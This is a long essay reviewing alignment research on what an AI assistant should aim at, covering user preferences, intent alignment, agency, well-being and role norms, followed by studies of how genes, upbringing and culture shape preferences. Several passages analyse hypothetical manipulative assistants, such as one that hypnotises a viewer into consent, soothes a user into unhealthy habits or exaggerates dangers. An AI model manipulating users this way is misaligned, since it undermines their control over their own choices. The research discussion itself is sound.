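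Sugden does not think the freedom to get what one wants must serve some further value, such as autonomy, though a critic might say that merely wanting something is no reason to get it. As a contractarian, he looks for arrangements that each person can value from her own point of view, and does not try to judge from outside what is good for everyone. If people value getting what they want when they want it, a contractarian can take that as given. This argument will not persuade anyone who thinks an assistant should aim at Alice's good whether or not she values it.

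In *The Opportunity Criterion*, Sugden (2004) turned the idea into a formal standard for assessing systems of allocating resources by the opportunities they give people. In his model, rational traders compete for profit by dealing with consumers whose preferences need not be coherent, and the resulting equilibrium meets the standard. Roughly, if someone is willing to pay for something, a trader who can supply it gains by offering it, even if the person's reasons for wanting it are odd.

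For an assistant, the criterion is whether Alice can get the dinner she chooses, rather than whether she ends up with the right one. Infante and colleagues reason similarly about governments, treating citizens as principals and public officials as their agents. Citizens who know that their choices depend on context may still want their agents to respect those choices.

The idea is less helpful when Alice says "just order me something", because she is asking for less choice, and a standard that favours more opportunity gives the assistant no basis for choosing a dish. Her refusal rule raises a different problem. Sugden accepts that someone who values this freedom in general may also welcome particular limits on it for the sake of her long-term interests. But being able to bind herself and being able to change her mind are both opportunities, and Alice can't have both on the same evening. *Taking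 psychology seriously*, which approaches the criterion from a psychological theory of motivation, calls it a step in the right direction but insufficient, because it takes too little account of psychology.

### Helping without knowing what someone would want on reflection

In 2012, Paul Christiano defined a goal through a vast hypothetical deliberation, but he later worked with a much simpler aim, which researchers call intent alignment. He defined an AI as aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants it to do. This definition doesn't require the AI to succeed, so an assistant that orders the wrong burger because it misread the menu can still be aligned. An assistant that pursues only its user's approval, as a product trained on user ratings might, is not aligned in this sense, however pleased the user is.

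Supporters of this aim argue that an assistant can help someone without knowing their extrapolated preferences, as people do for each other all the time. A well-motivated assistant can explain the options and their likely consequences, ask Alice which one she prefers, and act on her answer. If her answer would depend on how the question is phrased, the assistant can ask how she would like it phrased. This process resembles informed consent on a larger scale.

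In online discussions among alignment researchers, critics replied that asking good questions already requires much of the knowledge that the proposal is meant to do without. A robot that asks "Shall I move six centimetres to the right?" usually wastes its owner's time, but the question is vital if there is a cat between the robot and the wall. The robot has to know what its owner cares about to decide when to ask. It also has to infer what she wants from her answers, which requires assumptions about human minds that observation alone cannot supply. A very capable AI could technically satisfy the procedure with an ordinary-looking explanatory video whose colours happened to hypnotise one particular viewer into agreeing.

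A defender answered that a person could probably help even an alien, by first learning how it thinks and acting very cautiously until then. The critics doubted that anyone could learn this about a sufficiently alien mind. Still, both sides accepted that an AI can be aligned without knowing all of a person's values if it starts with enough structure to learn the rest, though they disagreed about how much it needs. An assistant that orders dinner probably needs only a modest amount, because Alice can correct a bad guess tomorrow. It needs more for decisions she can't reverse, or when it is persuasive enough to influence her corrections.

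A similar difficulty affects the proposal that an AI should avoid irreversible, high-impact actions until it understands its principal better, because whether an action is reversible depends on what the principal values. For someone who cares above all about preventing some future event, every month spent on anything else is an irreversible loss. An AI that is only slightly unsure of its principal's values can avoid any action that would be disastrous under a plausible reading of them, but if it has almost no idea what she values, that might rule out nearly every action.

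Another participant objected that Christiano's definition treats important problems, such as helping people understand their own values and protecting those values from manipulation, as matters of competence rather than alignment. An aligned AI might sincerely try to help and still produce moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. Christiano agreed that this problem was real but thought it was separate from alignment. He guessed that work on how society's values change was perhaps ten times less cost-effective than work on alignment. The definition is useful for dividing up research, but an assistant can satisfy it completely and still leave Alice with wants that its own suggestions created.

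### When the request depends on the frame

Any assistant that offers Alice a list of dinners has to put something first. Sunstein and Thaler describe a cafeteria director who knows that customers tend to take whatever is most prominent. She can't simply give them what they would choose anyway, because their choices depend on how she arranges the food. Sunstein and Thaler conclude that she should arrange it to make customers best off. An assistant committed to serving requests needs a different rule for presenting options, because the way it presents them influences what people request.

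Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a rule that relies on choices without looking for a true preference behind them. They describe each choice by a menu X and a frame d. The frame, which they call an ancillary condition, covers features such as the order of the options, the default or the time of choosing. C(X, d) is the set of options the person would be willing to choose from that menu in that frame. Option x then ranks above option y, written x P* y, if

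y ∉ C(X, d) for every admissible (X, d) in which X contains both x and y.

In words, x is better than y only if the person never chooses y when x is available, in any frame that counts.

Suppose Alice's food app offers a salad, a burger and a pizza, and opens with a banner about either fitness or treats. She would choose as follows.

| Dishes available | Fitness banner | Treats banner |
|---|---|---|
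| Salad, burger | Salad | Burger |
| Salad, pizza | Salad | Pizza |
| Burger, pizza | Burger | Burger |
| All three | Salad | Burger |

Alice is consistent under each banner. Her order is salad, burger, pizza under the fitness banner and burger, pizza, salad under the treats banner. She never takes the pizza under either banner when she could have the burger, so the rule ranks the burger above the pizza. It leaves the other two pairs unranked, because whether she takes the salad over the burger or the pizza depends on the banner.

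The gaps do not mean that Alice is indifferent. If the salad were exactly as good as both the burger and the pizza, those two would be equally good, yet the burger ranks higher. An assistant using the rule can drop the pizza whenever there is a burger. The rule does not help it choose between the burger and the salad, or between the salad and the pizza if there is no burger.

When the rule does rank options, its ranking is reliable in two respects. It never overrules a choice, because nothing can rank above an option that Alice would choose from the same menu in some admissible frame. Bernheim and Rangel prove that every other rule with this property draws fewer distinctions. The ranking also never forms a cycle. If a ranked above b, b above c and c above a, she could choose none of them from a menu of all three, but she has to choose something. Bernheim and Rangel also show that when framing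 has only small effects, the ranking is close to the one conventional economics would give.

An assistant can phrase a suggestion in countless ways, though, and each additional frame can remove rankings but never add one. If some clever wording would get Alice to pick the pizza over the burger, counting that wording as a frame would erase the only ranking in the example. Bernheim and Rangel recognise that choices could become almost useless as a guide if every frame counted, so they let the analyst exclude some.

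In the example, whoever decides which frame to exclude also decides what Alice should eat. Without the treats banner, the salad is best and the pizza worst, but without the fitness banner, the burger is best and the salad worst.

Bernheim and Rangel would exclude choices in which the person misperceives her options or fails to process available information. They mention American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left, even though they know that traffic comes from the right. This is not evidence that the visitors wanted to be hit. More controversially, they argue from neuroscience that cues associated with an addictive drug disrupt the brain's forecasting of rewards, so welfare judgements should rely on choices made without those cues, such as commitments made in advance. If Alice's evening craving works in the same way, her refusal rule should prevail over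 tonight's message. But one could also argue that only a hungry person properly appreciates food, and that the rule came from overthinking the matter in advance. Bernheim and Rangel describe both positions in a general discussion of choices that change with time, and say that choices alone cannot resolve the dispute.

Excluding a choice because Alice processed information badly means preferring what she would choose if she processed it well. That is an informed preference, and the standard for "well" is a modest idealisation procedure. Infante and colleagues therefore describe excluding suspect choices as a way of purifying the data. This is still more restrained than full extrapolation, because any ranking it produces has to agree with choices Alice would make in some ordinary situation. It can't impose a diet that only an unrecognisably wiser Alice would want.

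Other ways of picking the frames also have problems. Counting how often Alice chooses each dish is unreliable, because an analyst can add as many frames as they like and Alice may think most clearly in the rarest one. Asking her which banner to trust seems more respectful, but she also answers that question in some frame. If her answer differs under the two banners, the analyst has the same problem of deciding which answer to trust.

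## The case for aiming at agency, well-being or social norms instead

If an assistant can change Alice's answer by how it asks the question, then satisfying her preferences is a doubtful measure of how well it serves her. An estimate of her reflective preferences has the same problem if it starts from what she says. Some researchers therefore propose that an AI could aim instead to keep people able to form and pursue their own goals, to make their lives go well, or to meet the standards of its social role, as a good nurse or librarian does. Alice's preferences would still be evidence under any of these proposals, but satisfying them would not be the final aim.

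### Agency as a separate objective

In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue for protecting agency, meaning a person's real power over her present and future goals. They argue that an AI could serve someone's intent perfectly and still reduce this power, because the AI helps shape her intent.

They illustrate the point with two causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. In the first, which they take to represent most work on AI safety, a person's judgement guides the AI and no arrow leads into her judgement. This assumes that her intent has no causes, which they compare to believing that the mind stands outside the physical world. In the second, arrows lead into her judgement from biology, upbringing, society and the AI. This creates a loop in which her intent guides the AI, the AI changes her circumstances and opinions,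 and these change her intent.

The first diagram is unfair to the many researchers who worry about manipulation, and Mitelut and colleagues admit that it reflects their own impression of the field. An intent can also be a good guide even though it has causes, as Alice's wish to be healthy does. The loop is a problem because one of the causes of her intent is the system that the intent is supposed to direct. If an assistant can change what Alice approves of, her approval doesn't prove that the assistant is doing well.

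Mitelut and colleagues doubt that Alice would notice she was losing control, because of psychological research on the sense of agency, the feeling of causing one's own actions. On one leading theory, the brain predicts what an action will do, compares the prediction with sensory feedback, and produces the feeling when the two match. This is a good way to tell whether Alice moved her arm or somebody pushed it, but it doesn't reveal where her reasons for moving it came from. In experiments, people have felt responsible for events they did not cause, and have preferred actions they could control to actions with better results. In the case where her assistant soothed her into eating fast food contentedly, Alice would feel entirely in control of what she ate.

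They also suggest that an AI pre-empts a person's agency once it can predict her choices well enough, for example with 30% accuracy. That threshold seems much too low, because anyone who lives with Alice can probably predict her breakfast better than that without reducing her agency.

To build agency into an AI's objective, Mitelut and colleagues need a way to measure it. They define it as the future availability of options and freedoms that lead to well-being. The definition draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom, and on the "capabilities approach" of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, who hold that well-being depends on people's real opportunities as well as their achievements. At time t, a person has k goals available. A function f scores each goal by how much it would contribute to her long-term well-being and how able she is to achieve it. Her agency is the total:

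F(t) = f(g₁, t) + f(g₂, t) + … + f(g_k, t)

Before acting, the AI predicts how the action would change these scores. A plain total would let a large gain on one goal make up for the complete loss of another, so they multiply the new score of any goal that has lost value by a penalty factor ζ. The predicted agency after action a is then

K(a) = Σ U_i · f(g_i, t+1)

where U_i is 1 if the score of goal i has not fallen and ζ_i if it has.

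As written, this formula does not solve the problem. Suppose Alice has two goals, cooking well and eating out with friends, each with a score of 10, and ζ is 0.5. Her assistant could take over her evenings, raising the cooking score to 25 but ending the dinners with friends, so that their score falls to 0. Her total agency would rise from 20 to 25, and the penalty would not reduce it, because half of zero is zero. If the dinner score fell only to 8, the penalty would cut the total from 33 to 29. The rule therefore penalises a small loss but not a complete one. Subtracting a multiple of each fall in score would fix this. With a multiple of two, ending the dinners would bring the total down to 5, below the original 20, so the assistant would leave them alone.

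The AI chooses the action that maximises the sum of two terms:

E[H(a), I] + K_w(a)

The first term is the approval it expects from the person, where H(a) is her evaluation of the action and I is her intent. The second term extends the agency calculation to everyone the action affects.

One could object that a sensible intent already includes agency, since nobody who asks an AI to cure cancer wants to lose her freedom along the way. Mitelut and colleagues answer that an AI learns what a person intends from her evaluations, and she cannot evaluate effects she doesn't notice or understand. They also think people become easier to please as they become more predictable, so an AI that aims only to please people will tend to simplify their lives. They describe this outcome as inevitable.

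### Simulations of narrowing choice

They illustrate the argument with very simple simulations. In the first, a person picks at random among four actions 10,000 times. All four yield one unit on average, but some yield a little often and others a lot rarely. An AI watches and estimates the value of each action by temporal-difference learning, a standard method that here moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards each new result. At any given moment, the AI estimates one action to be the most valuable, although the person has no favourite.

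| Chance of a reward | Size of the reward | Average reward | How often the AI ranks the action first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 23% |
| 25% | 4 | 1 | 28% |
| 10% | 10 | 1 | 31% |
| 1% | 100 | 1 | 18% |

These differences come from the learning method. The estimate for the rarest reward jumps by about ten after a win, stays high for about twenty more tries, and then falls towards zero until the next win. Averaging all the results would bring the four estimates much closer together. Mitelut and colleagues accept that the result is trivial and fixable, and the AI's opinions do not yet affect the person.

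The second simulation leaves out the AI, and the person's surroundings push her valuations randomly up and down. Over 10,000 steps, she continues to choose the four actions about equally often. The third simulation brings back the AI, which suggests whichever action it estimates she values most. Each suggestion raises her valuation of that action by 1/200 of the size of the random influence. Over time, one action displaces the others, until all her reward comes from it.

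A nudge this small can matter because steady nudges add up, while random pushes mostly cancel out. Ten thousand pushes of one unit in random directions typically move the total by about 100 units, and ten thousand nudges of 0.005 in the same direction move it by 50. The nudge also tends to go to whichever action is already ahead, which makes that action more likely to get the next nudge.

Mitelut and colleagues then tried two remedies. The first, which other researchers had proposed for recommendation systems that polarise their users, was for the system not to update its picture of a user's values. This reduced the narrowing but didn't prevent it. The second was to forbid the AI to move any valuation past a fixed limit. This kept the person's choices varied, but Mitelut and colleagues call this result trivial too, since they had written the limit in by hand. They did not test the agency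 formula itself.

The simulations show that a weak, consistent influence can narrow a person's choices even if the AI is truthful and knows what she values. They do not show that an AI serving intent must do this, because the influence is built into the simulation and the AI never discovers or chooses it. The simulated person also never tires of anything, whereas a real Alice who ate burgers every night would probably start to want something else. In addition, the simulated person earned considerably more reward with the AI than without it. Someone who thinks only satisfaction matters could call that a success, so the narrowing counts as a harm only if the lost options mattered.

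### Which options count

Mitelut and colleagues concede that the full calculation may be intractable. An AI would have to decide how many people to model, which of their capacities to track and how far ahead to look, and the possibilities multiply with every step. They also accept that the requirement would slow AI down and does not ensure that an AI pursues the goals its designers give it.

One objection to protecting agency is that giving it up may be a reasonable bargain. Single cells gave up independent lives to form bodies, and people accept restrictions to live together. One reply is that somebody would have to make this decision for everyone else, and that handing nearly all control to an AI might never be safe, however well it had behaved until then.

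They suggest checking each proposed action against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a workable substitute for the calculation. Its articles protect equality, liberty and freedom of opinion, and prohibit slavery and arbitrary arrest. An AI could use such a list today, and it would rule out a plan to end an epidemic by enslaving the patients. But it is little help with Alice's dinner, because no article covers a gradual loss of interest in cooking or health. The substitute is therefore likely to miss the slow, unnoticed losses that motivated the proposal.

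Anyone measuring agency also has to decide which options count. A delivery app can offer Alice two hundred kinds of burger while she forgets how to cook. Mitelut and colleagues discuss a 2021 proposal by Franzmeyer and colleagues, in which an artificial agent helps another without knowing its goals, by maximising the number of situations the other can reach. The rule is sensible in a simple game, but in ordinary life the number depends on what counts as a separate situation. Mitelut and colleagues avoid this problem in their own definition by counting only goals that promote well-being, but an AI then needs some theory of well-being before it can measure agency.

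One argument for aiming at agency is that protecting Alice's agency requires much less of a theory of the good life than deciding what she should do with it. Deception, lost skills and contracts she can't cancel leave her worse off on most accounts of a good life. If her assistant is wrong about what is good for her, she can correct it more easily while she can still notice the mistake and act on it. An assistant that protects her agency could order tonight's burger, which closes off almost none of her future options, and still refuse to talk her out of caring about her health.

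### Well-being without a final answer

Mitelut and colleagues value options largely because people need them to live well, but an AI could instead aim directly at helping people live well. Laukkonen and colleagues, who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, call this "positive alignment": AI that remains safe and cooperative while actively supporting human flourishing in ways its users help define. They compare current AI safety to twentieth-century psychology, which focused on diagnosing and treating illness and knew much less about what makes a life go well. Their paper is a research agenda and reports no experiments.

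They object to using preferences as the target because users may prefer flattery to truth, or a quick answer to understanding the subject. But they don't replace these preferences with extrapolated ones, because they don't assume that human flourishing has a coherent endpoint. Philosophical traditions disagree about what flourishing is. Aristotle described it as meaningful activity in accordance with virtue, Confucian thinkers emphasise harmony and obligation, and Buddhists seek liberation from craving. The trade-offs between parts of a good life, such as health, friendship and material security, also depend on a person's age and wealth. And because people's identities form through their relationships, it is hard to separate one person's flourishing from that of her family and community.

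Laukkonen and colleagues add that people routinely misjudge what will make them better off, and cultures revise their values. They think an AI that treated any current answer as settled would become oppressive as circumstances and knowledge changed.

The likelihood of error is a stronger reason for caution than disagreement between traditions or the different needs of children and adults. If people often misjudge their own good, the developers of an AI will misjudge it too, and their mistake would affect millions of users at once. Disagreement between traditions does not show that there is no answer, since one of them may be right or better-informed people might disagree less. A single theory of well-being could also allow for the different needs of children and adults.

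Laukkonen and colleagues add perfectionism to the hedonist, desire and objective list theories of well-being. Perfectionism holds that people flourish by exercising human capacities well, such as through courage or practical wisdom. They do not choose among the four theories, and they expect the elements to support one another, since virtues help people achieve goals and achievement brings satisfaction. That is often true, but an assistant most needs a theory when the elements conflict. For example, a perfectionist assistant might encourage Alice to practise self-mastery on an evening when a hedonist assistant would order the burger.

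On this view, an assistant should remember Alice's long-term projects, show her the trade-offs and admit uncertainty about what would be good for her. When necessary, it should resist a passing wish that conflicts with a long-term goal she has stated. The relationship would be like that between a client and a lawyer, who offers better judgement but leaves the final choice to the client. The comparison fits most of these behaviours, but if Alice insists on a passing wish, the assistant can't easily both resist it and leave the choice to her.

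Current tests of whether AI supports flourishing mostly grade single answers. Laukkonen and colleagues also call for studies that follow users over time to see whether an assistant helps them grow or makes them dependent on it. For example, after a year of having an assistant plan her meals, Alice might know more about feeding herself, or less.

Such studies are slow, so they suggest quicker indicators. One is a change in a user's sense of autonomy, competence and relatedness, which self-determination theory treats as basic needs. But Mitelut and colleagues argue that people could satisfy all three needs while enslaved, by feeling close to their fellow captives, competent at their forced work and free to choose among the few options left to them. Alice's sense of autonomy could therefore rise while her control over her life fell. Another indicator, whether the assistant builds the skills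 a user needs to do a task unaided, is less vulnerable to this problem because it concerns what she can actually do.

An assistant that aims at flourishing still needs someone to define it. Laukkonen and colleagues want users and communities to do this, perhaps through a market in which a parent could buy a home-schooling version of an assistant from an educational charity. But if users define flourishing for themselves, the assistant is again serving their preferences, though considered ones about their lives as a whole. If the developer defines it, the assistant may become paternalistic. Laukkonen and colleagues list two open questions: when an AI may resist a person's stated wishes, and who has the standing to define what is good for that person.

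An incomplete account of flourishing can still be useful. A doctor can treat pneumonia without a full definition of health, and an assistant could help Alice sleep better, see her friends and learn to cook without deciding whether Aristotle's or the Buddha's account of a good life is right. Aiming at flourishing is most plausible where such accounts agree and where Alice can turn down the help. It offers much less guidance when she knowingly asks for something harmful.

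### A floor that almost any goal needs

Kazeev and Phan try to avoid defining a good life by specifying only what people need to pursue almost any goal, an approach they describe as "an objectivity of means, not of ends". People will usually do better with accurate information, competent help, honest dealings and predictable rules, whatever they want. Kazeev and Phan compare these to what John Rawls called primary goods, such as rights and income, which people have reason to want whatever else they want.

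On this view, the AI should maximise competence, meaning how well it solves the user's actual problem. Accuracy, honesty and lawfulness limit how it may do so, and it may not give up any of them for better results. If it can't respect all these limits any other way, it should decline the request.

Honesty has to limit what an AI does, because one that cared only about results would learn to lie to people for their own good. Patients with inflated confidence in a treatment are more likely to stick to it, and Alice might keep to her diet more reliably if her assistant exaggerated the danger of a single burger. Kazeev and Phan forbid such lies, along with flattery, which they see as the same deception used to win approval. The assistant couldn't frighten or soothe Alice with claims it doesn't believe, but it could choose its framing and emphasis, as an honest clinician would, and framing alone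 may be enough to change her order.

The floor also leaves open what the assistant should help Alice do. According to Kazeev and Phan, the user's goal determines what counts as a good result, and where people dispute the goal, choosing it is a legitimate trade-off between values. An assistant can be equally competent, honest and law-abiding whether it helps Alice get a burger or stick to her diet.

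Kazeev and Phan expect the objection that the floor is itself a product of the modern West. They grant that any defence of it comes from some tradition, but reply that each item is judged by something other than popular opinion: accuracy by the facts, competence by outcomes, honesty by what the system itself represents as true, and lawfulness by whether rules apply predictably and impersonally. This reply is convincing for accuracy but less so for lawfulness, because a government can apply an unjust law predictably. They say they are defending the uniform application of rules, not the content of every statute, which leaves open what an AI should do when a statute is unjust.

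The argument from useful means is also weaker for honesty, because a swindler benefits from other people's false beliefs as well as from accurate information. Kazeev and Phan concede that honesty and lawfulness are not guaranteed to serve every set of goals, yet they keep both as limits. That is probably right for an AI that serves many people, but it rests on a moral judgement about how people should treat each other as well as on what each of them needs.

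### Norms for the assistant's role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning each AI system with norms suited to its social role, which everyone with a stake in the system would negotiate. An assistant would be aligned with the ideal of a good assistant. They accept that scores learned from preferences can work for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people usually know how to weigh cost against quality. But a general-purpose assistant has to deal with preferences that are incomplete, change, and conflict across time. These preferences don't determine what it should do, so it needs norms about how to help people who have them.

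Human professions already have such norms. Laukkonen and colleagues, who draw on the proposal, suggest that an AI tutor should follow the professional ethics of teaching and an AI mediator should be fair and impartial. A tutor doesn't need a theory of what a student would want on reflection to refuse to write her essay, because writing it is not part of teaching her. The proposal still gives reflection a role, since Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also recommend following a person's informed preferences where possible.

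Much of how to treat Alice follows from the role of assistant. Suppose she had given her two conflicting instructions to a human assistant. A good one would probably remind her of the rule, make sure she meant what she said, and then do as she asked. He wouldn't pretend that the restaurant was closed, or encourage habits in her that made his own job easier, which is roughly what the soothing assistant did. We can therefore explain what was wrong with that assistant without deciding whether the earlier or the later Alice has more authority.

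The harder question is which role the assistant has. A waiter would bring the burger, while a dietitian might argue first. A sponsor in a recovery group, whom Alice had asked to hold her to a promise, might refuse to help at all. A general-purpose assistant could take on all these roles in one evening, and it has no long professional tradition to guide it. Alice might choose the role herself, and she seems to be trying to appoint a sponsor with her refusal rule. But people can dismiss their sponsors, so the norms would have to include a way for her to end the arrangement. For example, such a rule could reasonably lapse a day after she cancels it.

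Negotiation is supposed to settle such details. Laukkonen and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public participation in AI, recruited a thousand demographically representative participants to draft principles for a language model. The resulting model was less biased on several social dimensions and performed equally well on benchmarks. The experiment suggests that the public can write principles that developers can use, but it does not establish that everyone the model affects would accept them.

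Kazeev and Phan object that a negotiation among people with bad values may endorse those values. They cite the World Values Survey, in which fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that accepting a bribe on the job is never justifiable. If people there negotiated norms for an AI that handles permits, the norms might allow bribes. But what people tolerate under existing institutions may differ from what they would accept as a common rule. Someone who pays bribes because everyone else does might gladly agree to a ban on bribery that bound everyone, including the officials who take the bribes.

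This defence works only if the parties look for rules that all of them could reasonably accept, and someone has to decide what counts as reasonable. If organisers exclude unreasonable demands, their standard may determine the outcome before negotiations start. But if they admit every demand, a stubborn or powerful group can block an agreement or dictate its terms.

The answer that best fits the proposal is to reduce how much people need to agree on. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want many AI systems with different norms instead of one system aligned with humanity as a whole. People who disagree deeply about how to live often agree about what a pharmacist should do, and Alice and a neighbour who thinks her diet is foolish could accept the same rule about cancelled instructions. People will find it harder to agree on norms for a general-purpose assistant, because it fills many roles and one company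 may supply it to communities that would have negotiated different terms.

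## How genes, upbringing and culture shape what a person wants

Communities might negotiate different norms for an assistant because their members grew up wanting different things. Alice would probably want a different dinner if she had grown up in another country or with other parents. Her fondness for fast food goes back to childhood treats, and her past also shaped her wish to be healthy. It would make sense for an assistant to subtract all these influences and serve whatever preferences remained only if Alice has preferences that nothing outside her produced, and if outside influence makes a preference count for less. Studies of twins, children and countries give little support to the first assumption, and philosophers have found it hard to explain when the origin of a preference discredits it.

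### What twin studies measure

Researchers estimate the influence of genes mainly by comparing twins. Identical twins have almost the same DNA, while fraternal twins share about half of the DNA that varies between people. If both kinds grow up in equally similar surroundings, a closer resemblance between identical twins points to genes. The standard model divides the variation in a trait into a genetic part (A), a part due to surroundings that twins share (C), and a remainder (E) that includes individual experience and measurement error:

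A + C + E = 1

r(identical) = A + C

r(fraternal) = ½A + C

Here r is the correlation between twins. Subtracting the third line from the second gives

A = 2 × [r(identical) − r(fraternal)]

and A is the trait's heritability. In Finnish data on life satisfaction that Bartels (2015), in *Genetics of Wellbeing and Its Components*, analysed, the correlation was 0.30 for identical twins and 0.15 for fraternal twins, so the heritability was 30%.

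Bartels found 30 twin and family studies of well-being, with heritability estimates ranging from 0 to 64%. Her average of the independent estimates, weighted by sample size, was 36% for well-being (about 56,000 people) and 32% for life satisfaction (about 48,000). According to *Genetics, personality and wellbeing*, another meta-analysis found an average of 40%, and the estimates it combined differed by more than chance would explain. The heritability of well-being therefore varies, depending on culture, age and what exactly researchers measure.

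Genes seem to account for less of the variation in some economic preferences. In a trust game, one player decides how much money to send to another, who receives a larger sum and decides how much to return. *Oxytocin and Vasopressin Receptor Gene Polymorphisms*, a review, describes two twin studies by the economist David Cesarini and colleagues, who estimated the heritability of trust in this game at 10% in the United States and 20% in Sweden. The Swedish estimate is very uncertain (the interval runs from 3% to 38%), and the simple formula would give 48%, because the fraternal twins' choices hardly correlated. *Genetic Influences Are Virtually Absent for Trust* reports a study of twins and other relatives, whose inclusion lets researchers test some of the assumptions behind twin comparisons. The estimated heritability was 5% for trust in others and 13% for the belief that others trust oneself,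 and neither figure was statistically distinguishable from zero.

Genes explain more of the variation in food tastes, at least early in life. For children aged three to five, *A Brief Review of Genetic Approaches to the Study of Food Preferences* gives heritability estimates of 37% to 54% for liking vegetables and 51% to 53% for liking fruit.

Heritability is the share of the differences between people in a population that comes from genetic differences. It doesn't divide up any one person's traits, so these numbers don't mean that about a third of Alice's happiness, or half of her taste in food, is inborn. Her love of burgers required both a nervous system that responds to fat and salt and a world with burgers in it. Neither contributed a separate share, just as no particular share of a rectangle's area comes from its width.

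Heritability also depends on people's surroundings. If every child in a town ate identical meals, diet would no longer explain any of the differences in what they liked, so genes would explain a larger share of the differences that remained. Heritability would rise although nobody's genes had changed. A Norwegian study of young adult twins, listed by Bartels, may show a similar effect. The heritability of well-being was 51% for men and 54% for women when both twins were single, but 41% and 39% when both were married, perhaps because a spouse is a large influence that genes do not determine. The ranges of uncertainty overlap slightly, so the comparison is only suggestive.

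Twins can also influence each other, which makes a trait look more genetic than it is. In *Heritability and social interaction in labor market outcomes*, Card, Rothstein and Yi (2026) studied the earnings of American twins, including the part that depends on which firm employs them. Standard methods suggested that this part was substantially heritable, but the estimate fell a good deal when twins who worked at the same firm were left out. Similarly, if identical twins are more likely than fraternal twins to talk each other into a diet, a twin study could overstate the heritability of that choice.

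These results are a reason to be cautious about any single measure of well-being. Bartels reports correlations of 0.5 to 0.6 between overall well-being and either life satisfaction or happiness, so either one leaves roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the variation in overall well-being unexplained. She also notes that genes are the main source of stability in people's scores over time. A developer who compared Alice's life satisfaction with her neighbour's to see whose assistant was better would partly be comparing their temperaments. Comparing Alice's scores before and after she got the assistant would avoid some of this problem.

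### Childhood and economic experience

Children resemble their parents in what they want, though often only slightly. In a German survey described in *Intergenerational transfer of time and risk preferences*, children's willingness to take risks had a correlation of about 0.15 with their mother's and the same with their father's. Each parent's attitude accounts for only about 2% of the variation among the children. Parents supply both genes and an upbringing, so we cannot tell from the correlation which is responsible.

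A randomised experiment can isolate part of the effect of upbringing. In *The Formation of Prosociality*, Kosse, Deckers and colleagues (2020) studied how having a mentor for a year affected children in the German cities of Bonn and Cologne. According to their 2018 working paper, they recruited 590 families who had a child of about eight and who had a low income, parents without university-entrance qualifications, or a single parent. They offered the children of 212 randomly chosen families a place in a mentoring programme called Baloo and You, and the other 378 families formed the control group. The mentors, mostly university students, spent about an afternoon a week with the child, cooking, visiting a zoo or just talking. About three-quarters of the chosen children actually got a mentor, and they met on average 23 times, for 92 hours in total.

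Kosse and colleagues combined three measures into a score for prosociality, or concern for others. The children divided "stars", which they could exchange for toys, between themselves and another child. They also answered questions about whether people can be trusted, and their mothers rated how kind and helpful they were. After the mentoring year, the children whom the researchers had offered a place in the programme scored 0.273 standard deviations higher than the control group. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average child offered a place scored higher than about 61% of the control group. Two years later, the difference was still 0.217 standard deviations.

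CrimeSolutions, a review site run by the US Department of Justice, classifies the lasting effect as statistically significant but small. That is fair by the usual standards, although 92 hours is a very small part of a childhood. The result does not depend only on what mothers noticed or wanted to report, since their ratings showed the weakest effect of the three measures, and that effect was not statistically significant on its own.

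The programme did not change the children's patience or willingness to take risks. Kosse and colleagues plausibly explain this by noting that mentors and mothers hardly differed in these traits, whereas the mentors were on average much more prosocial. They attribute about 40% of the effect on prosociality to this difference in role models and another 20% to more time in conversation and other shared activities. This breakdown is less certain than the overall result because it assumes that the programme's unmeasured effects were unrelated to the measured ones.

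Suppose Alice had met such a mentor at eight and become more generous. If an assistant removed the mentor's influence to find the real Alice's preferences, it would have just as much reason to remove the influence of her parents, teachers and friends. It would then be left with an infant's desires, such as wanting milk, and no preference about generosity.

The experiment also shows why counting satisfied preferences is not enough to measure well-being. A child might want to keep all her stars before she meets her mentor, and keep them. A year later she might want to share them, and do so. She gets what she wants both times, so the count does not change, even if we think the mentor did her a lot of good. Reported happiness may reflect the difference. In German survey data, adults who are one standard deviation more prosocial report well-being that is 0.45 standard deviations higher. But this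 is only a correlation, and happy people may find it easier to be kind.

The economy people live through also affects how much financial risk they want to take. In *Depression Babies*, Malmendier and Nagel (2011) used surveys of American households from 1960 to 2007 and found that people who had experienced low stock returns over their lives so far were less willing to take financial risks and less likely to own stocks. Those who did own stocks put a smaller share of their money into them. *Depression Babies and Risk-Taking* (2009), a National Bureau of Economic Research summary of an earlier version, explains that the researchers measured each household's experience as a weighted average of returns over its lifetime. The effect of early experiences faded only very slowly.

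Researchers cannot randomly assign people to decades, so this evidence is weaker than the mentoring experiment. Cordes and Dierkes (2017), in *About depression babies and red diaper babies*, found that economic growth over a person's lifetime predicted whether people raised in West Germany owned stocks, but the pattern did not hold for everyone in the study. They link the difference to political education. What people learn from an experience seems to depend on what others have already taught them about it.

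It isn't clear that these investors differ in what they want. Malmendier and Nagel found that people who had experienced poor stock returns were also more pessimistic about future returns, and someone who expects stocks to fall has good reason to avoid them regardless of her taste for risk. An assistant could test this by showing a cautious investor a century of returns. If her caution disappeared, it had rested on a belief about the market. If she understood the figures and still couldn't sleep with her savings in stocks, her caution would look more like a preference. A measure of well-being that gave financial security the same weight for everyone would then underrate its importance to her, however she came to value it.

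### Differences between and within countries

Falk, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*, surveyed about 80,000 people in 76 countries that together contain roughly 90% of the world's population. One of the preferences they measured was patience, partly through five hypothetical choices between a payment today and a larger one in a year. They raised or lowered the later payment after each answer to narrow down how much extra each person needed before they would wait.

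Average patience differed significantly in 83% of all pairs of countries. The ten most patient populations were all in western Europe or the English-speaking countries that Europeans settled. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, middle-aged people were more patient than the young and the old, while in other countries patience declined steadily with age.

But only about a tenth of the variation in preferences was between countries, and the rest was between people in the same country.

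| Preference | Variation between countries | The same, if answers were very unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| Patience | 13.5% | 41% |
| Altruism | 12.3% | 37% |
| Returning favours | 12.0% | 36% |
| Taking risks | 9.0% | 27% |
| Trust | 8.2% | 25% |
| Punishing unfairness | 7.0% | 21% |

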